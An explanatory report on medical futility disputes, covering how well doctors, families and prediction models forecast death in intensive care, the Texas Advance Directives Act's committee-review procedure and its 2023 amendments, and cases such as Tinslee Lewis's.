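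In 122 cases (53%), the two estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points. The surrogate was the more hopeful in 98 of these and the less hopeful in 24. White and colleagues could divide the gap in 110 cases:

| Source of the gap | Cases | Share of the 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding and different belief | 65 | 59% |
| Misunderstanding only | 38 | 35% |
| Different belief only | 7 | 6% |

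Misunderstanding played some part in 94% of these cases and different belief in 65%. But the study counted a difference of any size, so a surrogate who guessed that the doctor's estimate was 25% when it was 20% had "misunderstood", even if nearly all of the gap between the surrogate's own estimate and the doctor's came from belief. One in five surrogates also did not recall any conversation about prognosis, so some had little to misunderstand. The figures show that clearer explanation would narrow many of these gaps, but not by how much.

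In interviews, 71 surrogates were more hopeful than the doctor. Thirty-four thought that staying hopeful would help the patient or protect themselves, 24 believed the patient had strengths the doctor did not know about, and 19 cited their religion. One spoke of sending "good vibrations". Such an answer may be more a show of support than an estimate of the patient's chances. MDedge reports that researchers in another study led by Zier warned that such optimism can lead surrogates to make decisions that protect themselves rather than follow the patient's values.

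On average the doctors forecast more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.83 against the surrogates' 0.74, though the surrogates still did far better than guessing. *A Multicenter Study of the Causes and Consequences of Optimistic Expectations* (White, Carson and colleagues, 2019) found that 45% of surrogates in twelve American units were markedly more hopeful than the doctor. Among patients who died, those with such a surrogate had spent 56% longer in intensive care.

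### How well current models forecast death

A statistical model could in principle give both sides a forecast that depends on neither the doctor's temperament nor the family's hopes. Hospitals have used severity scores for decades. APACHE, one of the best known, uses a patient's age, illnesses and early measurements to estimate the risk of death. Newer machine-learning models find patterns in the electronic records of thousands of earlier patients. The most important test of a model is external validation, in which developers try it on patients from hospitals whose data they didn't use to build it.

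On that test, recent models discriminate moderately well. For patients with brain injuries, *Creation and validation of a mortality risk prediction model for ICU patients* reports an AUROC of 0.691 for death within 28 days, compared with about 0.54 for two older scores, IMPACT and CRASH. For patients with sepsis on continuous dialysis, *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in sepsis-associated acute kidney injury patients* reports 0.752. A general model in *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data* reached 0.78 in 4,878 patients from a later period, which is an easier test than patients from a new hospital. Machine learning did about as well there as ordinary regression, so the limit may lie in what the records contain rather than in the algorithm. The San Francisco doctors scored 0.83, but with different patients, so the comparison is loose.

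The family wants to know the patient's actual risk of death, so a model used in a decision about one patient must be well calibrated as well as good at ranking patients. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk of death, about 30% die. Doubling every risk would leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the predicted risks would be far too high.

*Development and external validation of an admission-based model for 180-day mortality* describes a model that predicts death within 180 days in people with diabetes who have had a heart attack. It scored 0.857 on the patients used to develop it and 0.744 on 2,155 other patients. It predicted about 863 deaths in the second group, but only 563 patients died, so on average it overestimated their risk by about half.

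Correcting a model's forecasts for one hospital may not correct them for another. The model in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) initially overestimated risk, so its developers adjusted the forecasts using data from the hospital system where they had trained it. They then checked the calibration slope, which is 1 when forecasts are correctly spread and below 1 when high risks are too high and low risks too low. The slope was between 0.90 and 0.98 in the original system but 0.72 in outside hospitals, where the adjusted model still had a slightly smaller average error than APACHE.

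*ICare-DT* (2026), a model that continuously updates its forecasts for intensive care patients, had an AUROC of 0.798 for death within 48 hours, so it can rank patients by risk. But in each run no more than five of 11,498 forecasts reached a risk of 10%, so a doctor using it would almost never see a forecast that someone was likely to die. Its developers did not build it mainly to predict death and treat the death forecast as descriptive.

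Some models are better calibrated. The dialysis model's forecasts matched outcomes well in patients outside the group used to build it, though it slightly overestimated risk for high-risk patients. The brain-injury model's reported calibration slope is exactly 1.000 at every time point. This would be expected if the developers had refitted the model to the validation patients, so it is weak evidence that the model would be calibrated in a new setting.

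Few prediction models have been tested on patients as they arrive. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis, found external validation in fewer than half of the studies and very little prospective testing. Liu, Fan and Zou externally validated a model for stroke patients in *A Machine Learning Model for Predicting 28‐Day Mortality*, but concluded that it needs further trials before it is used to guide treatment.

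General-purpose language models may offer a newer way to predict outcomes. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* describes a Swiss study in which ChatGPT-4, now several generations old, scored 0.85 on cardiac arrest patients, against 0.83 for clinical scores. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether such outputs are reliable estimates of risk, since they can change with the wording of the prompt.

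### What a very accurate test still gets wrong

Suppose a hospital had a far better test than any of these. Of 1,000 patients in intensive care, 200 will die whatever anyone does, and 800 will live if treatment continues. The test flags 90% of those who will die (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of those who will live (its specificity).

| | Will die | Will live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test predicts death | 180 | 8 | 188 |
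| Test predicts survival | 20 | 792 | 812 |

The test flags 188 patients, and eight of them, or 4.3%, would have lived. If the hospital withdrew treatment from everyone flagged, those eight would die. That error rate is more than four times the 1% that people commonly associate with the 100-case rule. A test this good would have an AUROC of at least 0.89, well above those of the models described here.

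The error rate among flagged patients also depends on how many patients are going to die. If the proportion who will die is d, the share of flagged patients who would have lived is

(1 − specificity)(1 − d) / [sensitivity × d + (1 − specificity)(1 − d)]

If 5% of patients will die instead of 20%, the same test flags 45 patients who will die and 9.5 who will live out of every 1,000 tested, so the share of flagged patients who would live rises to 17%. A family asking how often the test is wrong when it predicts death needs this figure, which can't be worked out from the 99% specificity alone.

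Requiring two tests to agree helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. A second test with the same specificity would correct all but 1% of the eight mistaken predictions of death, leaving about one for every 12,500 patients. Requiring agreement would also miss more of the deaths, since both tests would flag only 162 of the 200. But the mistakes of real tests can share a cause. A sedative that has not worn off, for example, can suppress both a patient's reflexes and the brain's electrical activity, so that tests of each wrongly predict death.

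### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Doctors have the most developed tests for patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *The neurological phoenix* describes the 2025 European guidelines for these cases. Doctors wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts and rule out sedation and other confounding causes. They then look for at least two signs of a poor outcome, such as absent pupil and corneal reflexes, a highly abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), or extensive damage on a scan.

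A single test would not be enough to support a finding of futility. *cEEG and rEEG detection rates of prognostic indicators in cardiac arrest patients* pooled eight studies of routine EEG and found a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 97% for poor outcome. If two-thirds of 1,000 comatose patients are going to have a poor outcome, such a test would correctly flag about 333 of those patients and wrongly flag about 10 who would do well, so about 3% of the flagged patients would be errors. If the specificity is 92%, the lower end of the study's margin of error, that share rises to about 7%.

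Past withdrawals of treatment bias outcome data, because a patient whose life support is stopped after a poor prognosis usually dies whether or not the prognosis was right. In White and colleagues' San Francisco study, doctors had withdrawn life support from 66 of the 75 patients who died in hospital.

*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* followed 101 adults at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after 72 hours and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 67.3% had a poor outcome. Single signs were sometimes misleading, but no patient with two or more unfavourable signs had a good outcome. This supports the two-sign rule, but only the roughly 33 patients who did well could have revealed a false positive. No errors in 33 cases is compatible with a true false-positive rate of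 up to 9%. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, a review, reports similar uncertainty for individual EEG patterns. One pattern, a suppressed background with periodic discharges, has a recorded false-positive rate of zero, with an upper limit of 23.1%.

Machine learning has looked promising for predicting outcomes after cardiac arrest for some time. *Can artificial intelligence improve the diagnosis and prognosis of disorders of consciousness?* describes an earlier neural network that used EEG from 12 hours after the arrest to identify 58% of poor outcomes with no false positives. But a model can appear accurate because of data leakage, which occurs when information about the patients used to test it has influenced its training. *Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction* (2026) reports early experiments with an AUROC above 0.95 and a sensitivity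 above 85% at the 99% setting, but that sensitivity fell to about 32% on an independent test set.

Even a correct forecast of a poor outcome may not mean that the patient will die or remain unconscious. The German study defined a poor outcome as a score of 4 to 6 on the modified Rankin Scale, where 6 is death and 4 describes someone who cannot walk or manage bodily needs without help. A person who scores 4 may be awake, recognise family and hold a conversation. When doctors predict a poor outcome on this scale, the family still needs to ask them whether they expect the patient to die, remain unconscious, or live with a disability that the patient might have accepted.

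## How does Texas law let a hospital end treatment?

A Texas hospital can stop life-sustaining treatment over a family's objections if it follows the steps set out in section 166.046 of the Texas Advance Directives Act, which the legislature passed in 1999 and heavily amended in 2023. If the hospital follows those steps, its staff are immune from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline for stopping treatment.

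### Why Texas acted

In the late 1990s, Texas had three overlapping statutes on living wills, medical powers of attorney and out-of-hospital do-not-resuscitate orders. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (1999), inconsistencies between them confused both the people writing directives and the staff who had to carry them out. The official reason for the Act was to resolve this confusion by merging the statutes, and it had little to do with futility.

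Doctors and hospitals also wanted a legally safe way to stop treatment. The statewide task force behind the Act included doctors, nurses, hospitals, hospices and right-to-life organisations, according to *New Texas law simplifies end-of-life care planning*, an October 1999 report from Relias Media. The right-to-life groups complained that doctors withdrew treatment too easily, while the providers complained that futile treatment was too common and too hard to stop. Robert Fine, a task force member who directed clinical ethics for the Baylor hospitals in Dallas, said that staff there had tended to continue treatment they thought futile because they feared lawsuits.

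Governor George W. Bush vetoed an earlier bill in 1997, partly because he said it would have let doctors deny life-sustaining treatment to patients who wanted it. In 1999, the legislature unanimously passed an Act that lets doctors do this after a review, and Bush signed it. Texas Alliance for Life says the drafting took 14 months.

The task force never settled what "futile" means. Tom Mayo, a law professor who was a member, said there was no consensus in the group and probably none in the state. The members instead agreed on a procedure, which Fine called essentially the same as the one in the AMA's 1996 report. Texas attached legal protection to its procedure, whereas the AMA could only recommend its own to hospitals. *Resolution of futility by due process*, an article on the Act's early years, identifies Texas as the first state to create such a procedure outside the courts. In *Procedural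 Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms*, Pope explains that almost nobody wanted judges to handle these disputes because litigation is slow, expensive, adversarial and public. Judges typically order treatment to continue until a full hearing, and the patient often dies before then.

### The ten-day rule

Under the original rule, the procedure began when the attending physician, the doctor with primary responsibility for the patient, refused a request for treatment made in an advance directive or by the patient's surrogate. The hospital's ethics committee then reviewed the refusal. The doctor could not sit on the committee for that review, and treatment continued in the meantime. The family received at least 48 hours' notice of the meeting, could attend it, and had a right to a written explanation of the decision.

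If the committee agreed with the doctor and the family still wanted treatment, the doctor had to make a reasonable effort to find someone else willing to provide it. The patient paid for any transfer. The duty to treat lasted until the end of the tenth day after the family received the written decision and, in the later version of the rule, the patient's medical record. If the hospital had found no one willing to take over, it could stop treatment on the 11th day, according to D Magazine's *Duell Confident on Proposed Advance Directives Reform* (2013).

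Section 166.045 of the Texas *Health and Safety Code*, which is still in force, protects doctors, hospitals and health professionals who have complied with section 166.046. They are not civilly or criminally liable, and the licensing board cannot discipline them. On this wording, they are immune if they followed the required steps, even if the prognosis was wrong.

Doctors do not have to use the procedure. A doctor who refuses a treatment request without using it must continue treatment until the family has had a reasonable opportunity to arrange a transfer, but is not guaranteed immunity afterwards. Fine pointed out in 1999 that a hospital that ignored the new process was no worse off than before, because it could still win or lose in court.

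The same review applies when a family wants treatment to stop and the doctor insists on continuing, but the law sets no date by which treatment must stop. If the committee's decision does not settle the dispute, the doctor only has to help look for someone willing to stop the treatment.

Pope concluded in 2016 that the Act was "far more efficient than it is fair", judging it by the standards of fair procedure that American courts apply to government decisions. He took no position on whether doctors should be able to stop treatment without consent, and thought modest amendments could fix the Act's faults.

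### The procedure since September 2023

Legislators had filed bills to change the Act since 2007. One obstacle was a demand from Texas Right to Life and others that hospitals keep treating a patient until another facility agreed to take over. West's article for the Texas Medical Association, *'Fighting Our Best'*, describes how Representative Stephanie Klick brought the opposing groups together for a dozen meetings of three to five hours each. The doctors accepted longer waiting periods instead of an open-ended duty to treat. The legislature then passed House Bill 3162 by 136 votes to 1 in the House and 31 to 0 in the Senate. It applies to treatment decisions made on or after 1 September 2023.

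The procedure now covers only patients who lack the capacity to decide or cannot communicate. Under the old wording, a hospital could also use it against a patient who was personally asking for treatment. The patient does not have to be close to death. Doctors cannot use the procedure to withdraw treatment from a pregnant patient.

The hospital must now give the surrogate seven calendar days' written notice of the committee meeting, unless both sides agree in writing to a shorter period. The notice must name the person in charge of the transfer search and list the factors the committee will consider. The notice comes with a state registry of providers and referral groups that may be willing to take such patients or help place them.

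The surrogate may bring the patient's spouse, parents and adult children to the meeting, along with up to four other people, such as a lawyer, an outside doctor or a patient advocate. They can explain why they want treatment and respond to what the staff present. The committee then deliberates without the family or the clinicians treating the patient. The surrogate learns only each member's first name, last initial and title. Section 166.046 doesn't require any member to come from outside the hospital, so the doctor's colleagues may decide the dispute.

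After the committee meets, the surrogate receives the decision and the reasons for it in writing. The committee must list the medical conditions it identified, including any disability it considered, and name the facilities the hospital contacted before the meeting, with any reasons they gave for refusing the patient. The surrogate can also get the medical record for the whole hospital stay. Under the old rule, the hospital did not have to provide more than the last 30 days.

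The search for another hospital now starts when the family receives notice of the committee meeting, rather than after the committee has ruled. If a facility refuses the patient, staff must ask whether it would be more likely to accept the patient after a tracheostomy or a percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy. A tracheostomy makes an opening in the neck through which a ventilator can be connected to the windpipe, and the gastrostomy places a feeding tube through the abdominal wall into the stomach.

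Doctors' duty to perform procedures needed for a transfer covers only these two operations, although the Texas Tribune's *New Texas law increases hospital notice before removing patients from life support* reported that it covers any such procedure. The duty applies only if a facility able to provide the disputed treatment has indicated that it would be more likely to accept the patient after the operation. The attending physician must judge the operation reasonable and necessary for the transfer. The doctor who would perform it must consider it medically appropriate and have the necessary training and hospital privileges. The hospital must have the resources, and the surrogate must consent.

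The start of the 25-day period depends on whether an operation is due. If none is due, the surrogate receives a "start notice", and the period begins the next calendar day. If one is due, the surrogate receives a "delay notice", and the period begins the day after the operation. If only the surrogate's consent is missing, the surrogate has 24 hours to give it before the hospital can issue a start notice instead. The Texas Hospital Association's *House Bill 3162* (2023), a guide for its members, points out that the law sets no deadline for operating. A hospital that delays the operation also delays the day when it may stop treatment. Once the 25 days have begun, only a court can extend them.

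After the 25th day, the hospital may stop the ventilator, dialysis and other life-sustaining treatment, but not pain relief or comfort care. A separate rule protects food and fluids given by tube. These must continue unless, in reasonable medical judgement, they would:

- hasten the patient's death;
- seriously worsen life-threatening medical problems, without enough benefit to outweigh this;
- cause substantial, irremediable and objectively measurable physical pain that the benefit does not outweigh;
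- be ineffective in prolonging life;
- go against the clearly documented wishes of the patient or surrogate.

This exception matters most for patients in a vegetative state who breathe unaided. The hospital cannot use the procedure to remove such a patient's feeding tube if it is keeping the patient alive without complications and neither the patient nor the surrogate has refused it. A patient who is just as unaware but needs a ventilator could lose it after 25 days.

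A hospital can end treatment without repeating the notice, the meeting or the 25-day wait if a patient returns to the same hospital within six months of a committee decision that life-sustaining treatment is inappropriate. The attending physician and a second doctor, who must belong to the ethics committee, must first decide that the patient's condition is no better.

### One patient under both rules

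Suppose that on 1 October a hospital gives a patient's daughter written notice of a committee meeting. The committee meets as soon as the law allows, agrees with the doctor, and gives her all the necessary documents the same day. No other hospital will take her father, and no court intervenes. The last column shows what happens if a facility asks for a tracheostomy and surgeons perform it on 15 October.

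| Step | Before September 2023 | Now | Now, with a tracheostomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the meeting | 1 October | 1 October | 1 October |
| Committee meets and issues its decision | 3 October | 8 October | 8 October |
| Last day of required treatment | 13 October | 2 November | 9 November |
| First day treatment may stop | 14 October | 3 November | 10 November |

The shortest possible wait has therefore grown from 13 days to 33. Fine estimates that in practice the whole process took about 14 days under the old rule and takes about 35 now. He worries that the extra time will prolong the lives of some patients who are ready to die. John Seago, the president of Texas Right to Life, wants a longer wait and told the Tribune that 25 days "is not anywhere close to where we want to be".

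Three extra weeks help mainly when another facility is willing to take the patient. A family waiting for a bed there may benefit a great deal. If every hospital has refused on principle, the family gains time with the patient but probably not a different outcome.

### Five considerations and a ban on judging quality of life

Before 2023, the Act gave committees no criteria for deciding whether treatment was inappropriate. A committee must now consider the patient's well-being, but it may not make any judgement on the patient's quality of life. To decide whether a requested treatment is "medically inappropriate", it must consider whether the treatment:

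1. prolongs the natural process of dying or brings death sooner;
2. causes physical pain that is substantial, cannot be relieved and can be measured objectively, without enough benefit to outweigh it;
3. is medically contraindicated, in that it seriously worsens life-threatening problems and its benefit does not outweigh this;
4. is consistent with the prevailing standard of care;
5. goes against wishes that the patient has clearly documented.

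Section 166.046 lists considerations rather than giving a definition. It does not specify how many must count against treatment or how much weight each should have. Two committees could reach opposite decisions about the same patient and both comply with the law.

The section also provides that a decision based on any of these considerations "is not a judgment on the patient's quality of life". Legislators can define the phrase that way for legal purposes, but this does not change how a committee has to reason. To decide whether the benefit of treatment outweighs the pain, its members must put some value on the life treatment would prolong. They may value a month of life so highly, whatever the patient's condition, that hardly any pain would outweigh it, but if they value the month less because the patient will spend it confused and unable to leave bed, they have judged the patient's quality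 of life.

The standard of care raises a harder problem when a permanently unconscious woman is stable on a ventilator and her family wants treatment to continue. She feels no pain, the ventilator is not making any other condition worse, and she has no documented wishes against it. The committee might argue that the ventilator is prolonging the process of dying, but that is hard to defend when she could live for years.

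The doctor's best argument is that ventilating her indefinitely is inconsistent with the prevailing standard of care. But many doctors will justify that standard by saying that she cannot benefit from being alive. Kon and colleagues reasoned similarly when they called intensive care generally inappropriate for patients who will never perceive its benefits. So the committee is not allowed to decide for itself that unconscious life is not worth prolonging, but it may apply a professional standard that depends on that belief.

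Without the provision, a family could challenge almost any weighing of pain against benefit as a forbidden judgement, and the hospital could not be sure of its immunity. The ban on such judgements still has some effect, though it limits the reasons a committee can give more than the decisions it can reach. The committee cannot openly give a patient's poor quality of life as its reason, and it must certify in writing that it has complied with the ban.

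### Disabilities the patient already had

The 2023 amendments also bar a committee from considering a disability that the patient had before the current admission, unless that disability is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) describes this as a prohibition on considering disabilities and omits the exception.

Suppose a man who has used a wheelchair for years enters the hospital with severe pneumonia. If only his legs are paralyzed, the paralysis does not affect whether a ventilator will help him, so the committee must ignore it. If he has a muscle disease that also weakens his breathing, the committee may consider the disease because it affects his chance of coming off the ventilator.

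The surrogate can argue at the meeting that a disability is irrelevant, but the committee decides. The rule also does not cover a disability that begins during the admission, such as brain damage after a patient's heart stops in hospital.

### What a court can decide

A surrogate can ask a district or county court to extend the 25 days. The judge must grant the extension if the surrogate proves it more likely than not that there is a reasonable expectation of finding a willing doctor or facility if the family has more time. Otherwise, the judge cannot grant one under this provision. The section sets no maximum length for an extension.

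When a family asks for more time, the court rules on the search for a transfer, not on whether treatment is futile. Fine explained this in 1999, and the 2023 amendments did not change it. If a respected neurologist believes the patient has been misdiagnosed but no hospital is willing to take over, the neurologist's opinion might help persuade one, but it is not itself a ground for more time. A family that accepts the diagnosis might still win an extension because a nursing facility expects to have a bed in two weeks.

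The extension procedure gives families much less than the outside appeal that the five critical-care societies recommended in 2015, in which a judge could overrule the hospital. It does not give them a second hearing on whether treatment should continue, although they can bring other kinds of lawsuit, including constitutional challenges to the Act.

### The 2025 session and other states

The legislature did not change the procedure in 2025. Representative Lacey Hull introduced a bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2072* (2025), that would have made it a first-degree felony to cause a patient's death by withholding or withdrawing treatment against a directive or a surrogate's decision without following the procedure. It would also have removed the time limit for suing over such a death. As of July 2026, the state code contained neither provision, and the legislature had last amended section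 166.046 in 2023.

Few other states give families a fixed period before treatment can stop. According to the Tribune, most simply provide that doctors need not give futile treatment. Seago told the paper that this vague rule can make it easier for families to challenge a withdrawal in court. *Medical futility in Texas* describes the state's combination of a time limit, a mandatory committee review and probable complete immunity as unique in America. Virginia's 14-day limit gives families less time than in Texas to find another hospital, but a court there can review the decision itself, so they have a better chance of getting a judge to consider whether the doctors are right.

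## What has happened when the Texas procedure was used?

Texas hospitals did not have to report their use of the procedure until September 2023, so evidence about its first 24 years comes mostly from hospitals that chose to publish figures or answer surveys, and from a few lawsuits.

### What hospitals reported

The earliest figures are from Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas. Robert Fine and Tom Mayo, who had both served on the task force behind the Act, described the Act's first two years there in *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003). Their numbers appear in the slides for a debate between Fine and Pope (2010), *Approaching Medical Futility*. Baylor had 47 futility consultations, and routine counselling settled 37. The other ten went to formal review, where the committee rejected the doctor's view in four. In the remaining six, the family received a letter that started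 the ten-day wait. Three of those families then agreed to stop treatment, and the other three patients died during the wait, so Baylor did not stop treatment over a family's objection in those two years.

The Act probably doesn't explain all this agreement, because Baylor's families had usually agreed before it existed. Pope reports that the hospital had 14 futility cases in the twelve months before the Act. Two of those patients died during the consultations, and the other twelve families all agreed to stop treatment, though one took about a month. The number of cases did rise, to 36 in the first sixteen months under the Act. Doctors may have been more willing to raise a dispute once the law protected them.

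Smith and colleagues ran the broadest survey, published in 2007. They wrote to 409 hospitals and received 197 usable replies. Fifty-eight hospitals had used the procedure, but only 40 gave usable counts, reporting 256 cases between 1999 and 2004. Committees agreed with the doctor in 178 of them (70%). Pope gives the outcomes: 71 families agreed to stop treatment, 30 patients transferred, 78 died before the ten days were up, and eight improved, leading doctors to reassess their treatment. Another 78 were still alive when the ten days ended. Hospitals stopped treatment for 33 of these and continued it for 45. The outcomes add up to 265, nine more than the number of cases, so either some patients were counted twice or there was a counting error.

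First Things' *Report on Texas Futile Care Law Shows Danger of Duty to Die*, a hostile commentary, quotes the survey's conclusion that a few patients got better after committees had agreed that their treatment was inappropriate. If all eight patients who improved belong in that group, they are 4.5% of the 178. More might have improved with longer treatment, since treatment was withdrawn from many of the others before anyone could find out. But "improved" may mean little for a patient who was still on a ventilator.

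A third set of figures, also in Fine and Pope's slides, covers five years at eleven large hospitals and two years at five others. These hospitals issued 65 ten-day letters, or about one per hospital per year. The slides also give an estimate of 974 futility consultations. That is exactly a third of the 2,922 ethics consultations of all kinds, so it looks like an assumed fraction rather than a count.

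| | Formal reviews | Rulings for the doctor | Transferred | Died waiting | Treatment stopped over objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baylor, first two years | 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Smith and colleagues, 40 hospitals, 1999–2004 | 256 | 178 | 30 | 78 | 33 |
| Sixteen hospitals, two or five years each | not given | 65 | 11 | 22 | 27 |
| Memorial Hermann, 2000–2013 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 7 | 15 |

Hospitals stop treatment over an objection in only a small share of all disputes, as defenders of the Act often point out. At the sixteen hospitals, it happened in 27 of an estimated 974 futility consultations, or about 3%. The relevant figures for a family that has just received the letter are higher. Once a committee had ruled for the doctor, hospitals stopped treatment in 19% of the cases in Smith and colleagues' survey, 42% at the sixteen hospitals and half at Memorial Hermann in Houston.

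Later surveys suggest that hospitals rarely use the procedure, though the counts vary widely. Lunsford (2014), a vice president of the Texas Hospital Association, told a fact-checking website that members had used it twice in 2009, once in 2010 and 21 times in 2011. In another survey by the association, 202 hospitals reported 30 uses between 2007 and 2012. Ten of those patients died during the ten-day wait, six transferred, and four received treatment after it ended. Pope extrapolates from this survey to about 15 uses and five withdrawals a year statewide, but doubts that the replies are representative. Memorial Hermann alone stopped treatment for 15 patients in about fourteen years, which would be a large share of such a small statewide total. A survey published in 2020 counted four uses in two years at 94 hospitals.

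None of these figures measures what Pope calls the "shadow effect". A family that knows the hospital can eventually stop treatment may give in long before anyone starts the procedure, and the hospital will record that dispute as an agreement. No one knows how many families did so. The surveys also depend on what staff remembered or had written down, and they did not assess whether the committees were right.

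### Sun Hudson, Emilio Gonzales and Chris Dunn

In *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*, the 2020 appeal decision about Tinslee Lewis, Birdwell summarises two earlier disputes over children, one of them about Sun Hudson. Sun was born with thanatophoric dysplasia, a fatal genetic disease, and needed a ventilator to breathe. When Texas Children's Hospital in Houston proposed to stop the ventilator, his mother did not challenge the Act itself but asked a court for more time to find another hospital. The trial court refused. In 2005 an appeals court reversed that decision, but only because of an error over whether the trial judge should have stepped aside. The trial court then refused again because it saw no reasonable expectation that anyone else would treat him. The hospital removed the ventilator the next day, and he died.

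Emilio Gonzales had Leigh's disease, a progressive illness that eventually destroys all brain function. In March 2007, when he was sixteen months old, his mother sued a children's hospital in Austin, arguing that the Act was unconstitutional. A probate judge ordered the hospital to keep treating him until a hearing, but he died in May before it took place. Relias Media's *Is care ever futile?* described right-to-life and disability groups, churches and civil liberties organisations taking sides over the law, and quoted Fine on the "hard-knuckle politics" of the dispute.

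Houston Methodist Hospital admitted Chris Dunn, an adult, in October 2015 with a mass on his pancreas that was damaging other organs, and he soon needed a ventilator. In November the ethics committee agreed with his doctors that treatment should stop, over the objection of his mother, Evelyn Kelly. Lawyers working with Texas Right to Life obtained a restraining order. The hospital continued treating him, and he died in December, about a month after it could otherwise have stopped.

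Kelly continued the lawsuit because she wanted a ruling that the Act was unconstitutional. The trial judge held that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. Since the hospital had treated Dunn until he died, it had not deprived him of anything, and Kelly could not show that she was likely to face the same situation again. The judges left the committee process in place without deciding whether it was constitutional, although the Texas Medical Association, which supported the law in court, wrote that they had "effectively upheld" it. Other challenges were likely to fail in the same way if the patient died first, but Tinslee Lewis lived long enough for an appeals court to consider the constitutional question.

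### Tinslee Lewis

Tinslee Lewis was born eight weeks early in February 2019 with a severe form of Ebstein's anomaly, in which the right atrium is enlarged and misshapen. Her heart filled 90% of her chest, about twice the normal share, and squeezed her lungs. Surgeons at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth operated on her several times. Ventilation scarred her lungs, and she began to have crises, which could be triggered even by a diaper change, when their blood vessels constricted and her oxygen level fell sharply.

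After a particularly severe crisis in July 2019, she needed the ventilator continuously and doctors kept her deeply sedated. They concluded that more surgery would not help, that she would not improve and that she was suffering. Some nurses chose shifts that let them avoid caring for her. Her mother, Trinity Lewis, did not accept that her daughter was suffering in the way the staff described or that she could not recover. Children's hospitals in Boston and Houston reviewed the case, agreed that no further operation would help, and declined to take her.

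On Friday 25 October the hospital notified her mother that its ethics committee would meet the following Wednesday. Twenty-two members attended, 19 of them hospital employees. They heard from the attending physician, the mother and the grandfather, deliberated for 30 to 45 minutes, and unanimously supported the doctor. The committee wrote that restoring her health was "unattainable", that treatment could bring no other medical benefit, and that it was in her best interest to die naturally. The hospital promised to continue treatment until 10 November. Her mother supplied a long list of other hospitals, but none agreed to take her.

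Tinslee's mother, Trinity Lewis, sued on the last day, and a judge ordered treatment to continue until a hearing, where the attending physician testified that Tinslee would probably not live another six months even with treatment. The trial court refused an injunction in January 2020, but the appeals court kept treatment going during the appeal and ruled for Lewis in July. The Texas Tribune reports that Tinslee went home in April 2022 and celebrated her fourth birthday the following February. She left the hospital with a portable ventilator, 29 months after doctors there could have stopped ventilation.

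Her doctors' forecasts were therefore wrong. She lived for years rather than months, and she improved enough to leave intensive care. The committee was also wrong that treatment could bring no medical benefit, if going home counts as one. Its members had voted unanimously, and the outside hospitals had missed the mistake too. Those hospitals had assessed her largely from Cook Children's records and conversations with its doctors, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared. The extra two weeks that Texas added to the waiting period in 2023 would not have saved her, because no hospital had agreed to take her and she needed more than two years.

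But her case can't be used to judge how often committees are wrong, because it is famous partly for her survival. When treatment is stopped, the patient usually dies and a mistaken forecast goes undetected, as in the studies of cardiac arrest. Her survival also doesn't prove that she was free of suffering in 2019. Someone could know that she would one day go home and still think that months of sedation and repeated crises were too much to impose on a baby. More people would have held that view if she had died in the spring of 2020, after many more crises, although the ethical question would have been the same.

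### Was the hospital acting for the state?

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law, which includes fair procedures. It generally does not bind private organisations, and Cook Children's is a private non-profit hospital. Trinity Lewis sued under section 1983, a federal statute that allows claims against those who violate constitutional rights while acting for the state. She therefore had to show that a private hospital using the Texas procedure was a "state actor".

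Two of the three appeals judges agreed with her. Birdwell reasoned that a private body acts for the state when it exercises a power that traditionally belongs to the state alone. He found two such powers here: overriding a parent to protect a child, and deciding which ways of dying are lawful. He illustrated the second with the case of a Texas doctor whom prosecutors had charged with homicide after she took a patient off a ventilator and blocked the breathing tube with her finger. The state decides when ending a patient's life support is a crime, and Birdwell concluded that Texas had handed that decision to hospitals by giving immunity to doctors whose committees agree with them.

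The hospital replied that it had made a private medical decision, which the state merely oversaw. It relied on a federal ruling that legal protection for a hospital's peer-review committee, which investigates doctors' competence, does not make the hospital part of the state. Gabriel dissented on this point in *T.L. v. Cook Children's Medical Center*. According to the Texas Second Court of Appeals staff's *Summaries of Civil Opinions and Published Criminal Opinions Issued* (2020), Gabriel reasoned that decisions about life-sustaining treatment involve the public interest but have never belonged exclusively to the state.

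The dissent is persuasive about most decisions to stop life support, since doctors and families agree on them every day without asking a judge. The majority's best reply is that this hospital was overriding a parent, which usually requires a court order. Even so, that power probably does not belong to the state alone, since Texas doctors may refuse treatment without using the procedure, at their own legal risk.

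The Texas Attorney General sided with the mother and, in the *Brief of the State of Texas as Amicus Curiae*, asked the trial court to declare the state's own statute unconstitutional. The Texas Alliance for Life, the state's Catholic bishops and the Coalition of Texans with Disabilities joined the medical and hospital associations in defending the statute.

### What fair procedure would have required

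Having found that the hospital was acting for the state, the majority then considered whether Trinity Lewis had received adequate notice and a real chance to be heard. Birdwell thought she probably had not. She had two full working days and part of a third to prepare, and nobody had told her before then that the committee would make the final decision. She needed another specialist's opinion to contest the prognosis, but the average wait for a new patient to see any cardiologist was 12 days in Dallas or Houston and 45 in Boston.

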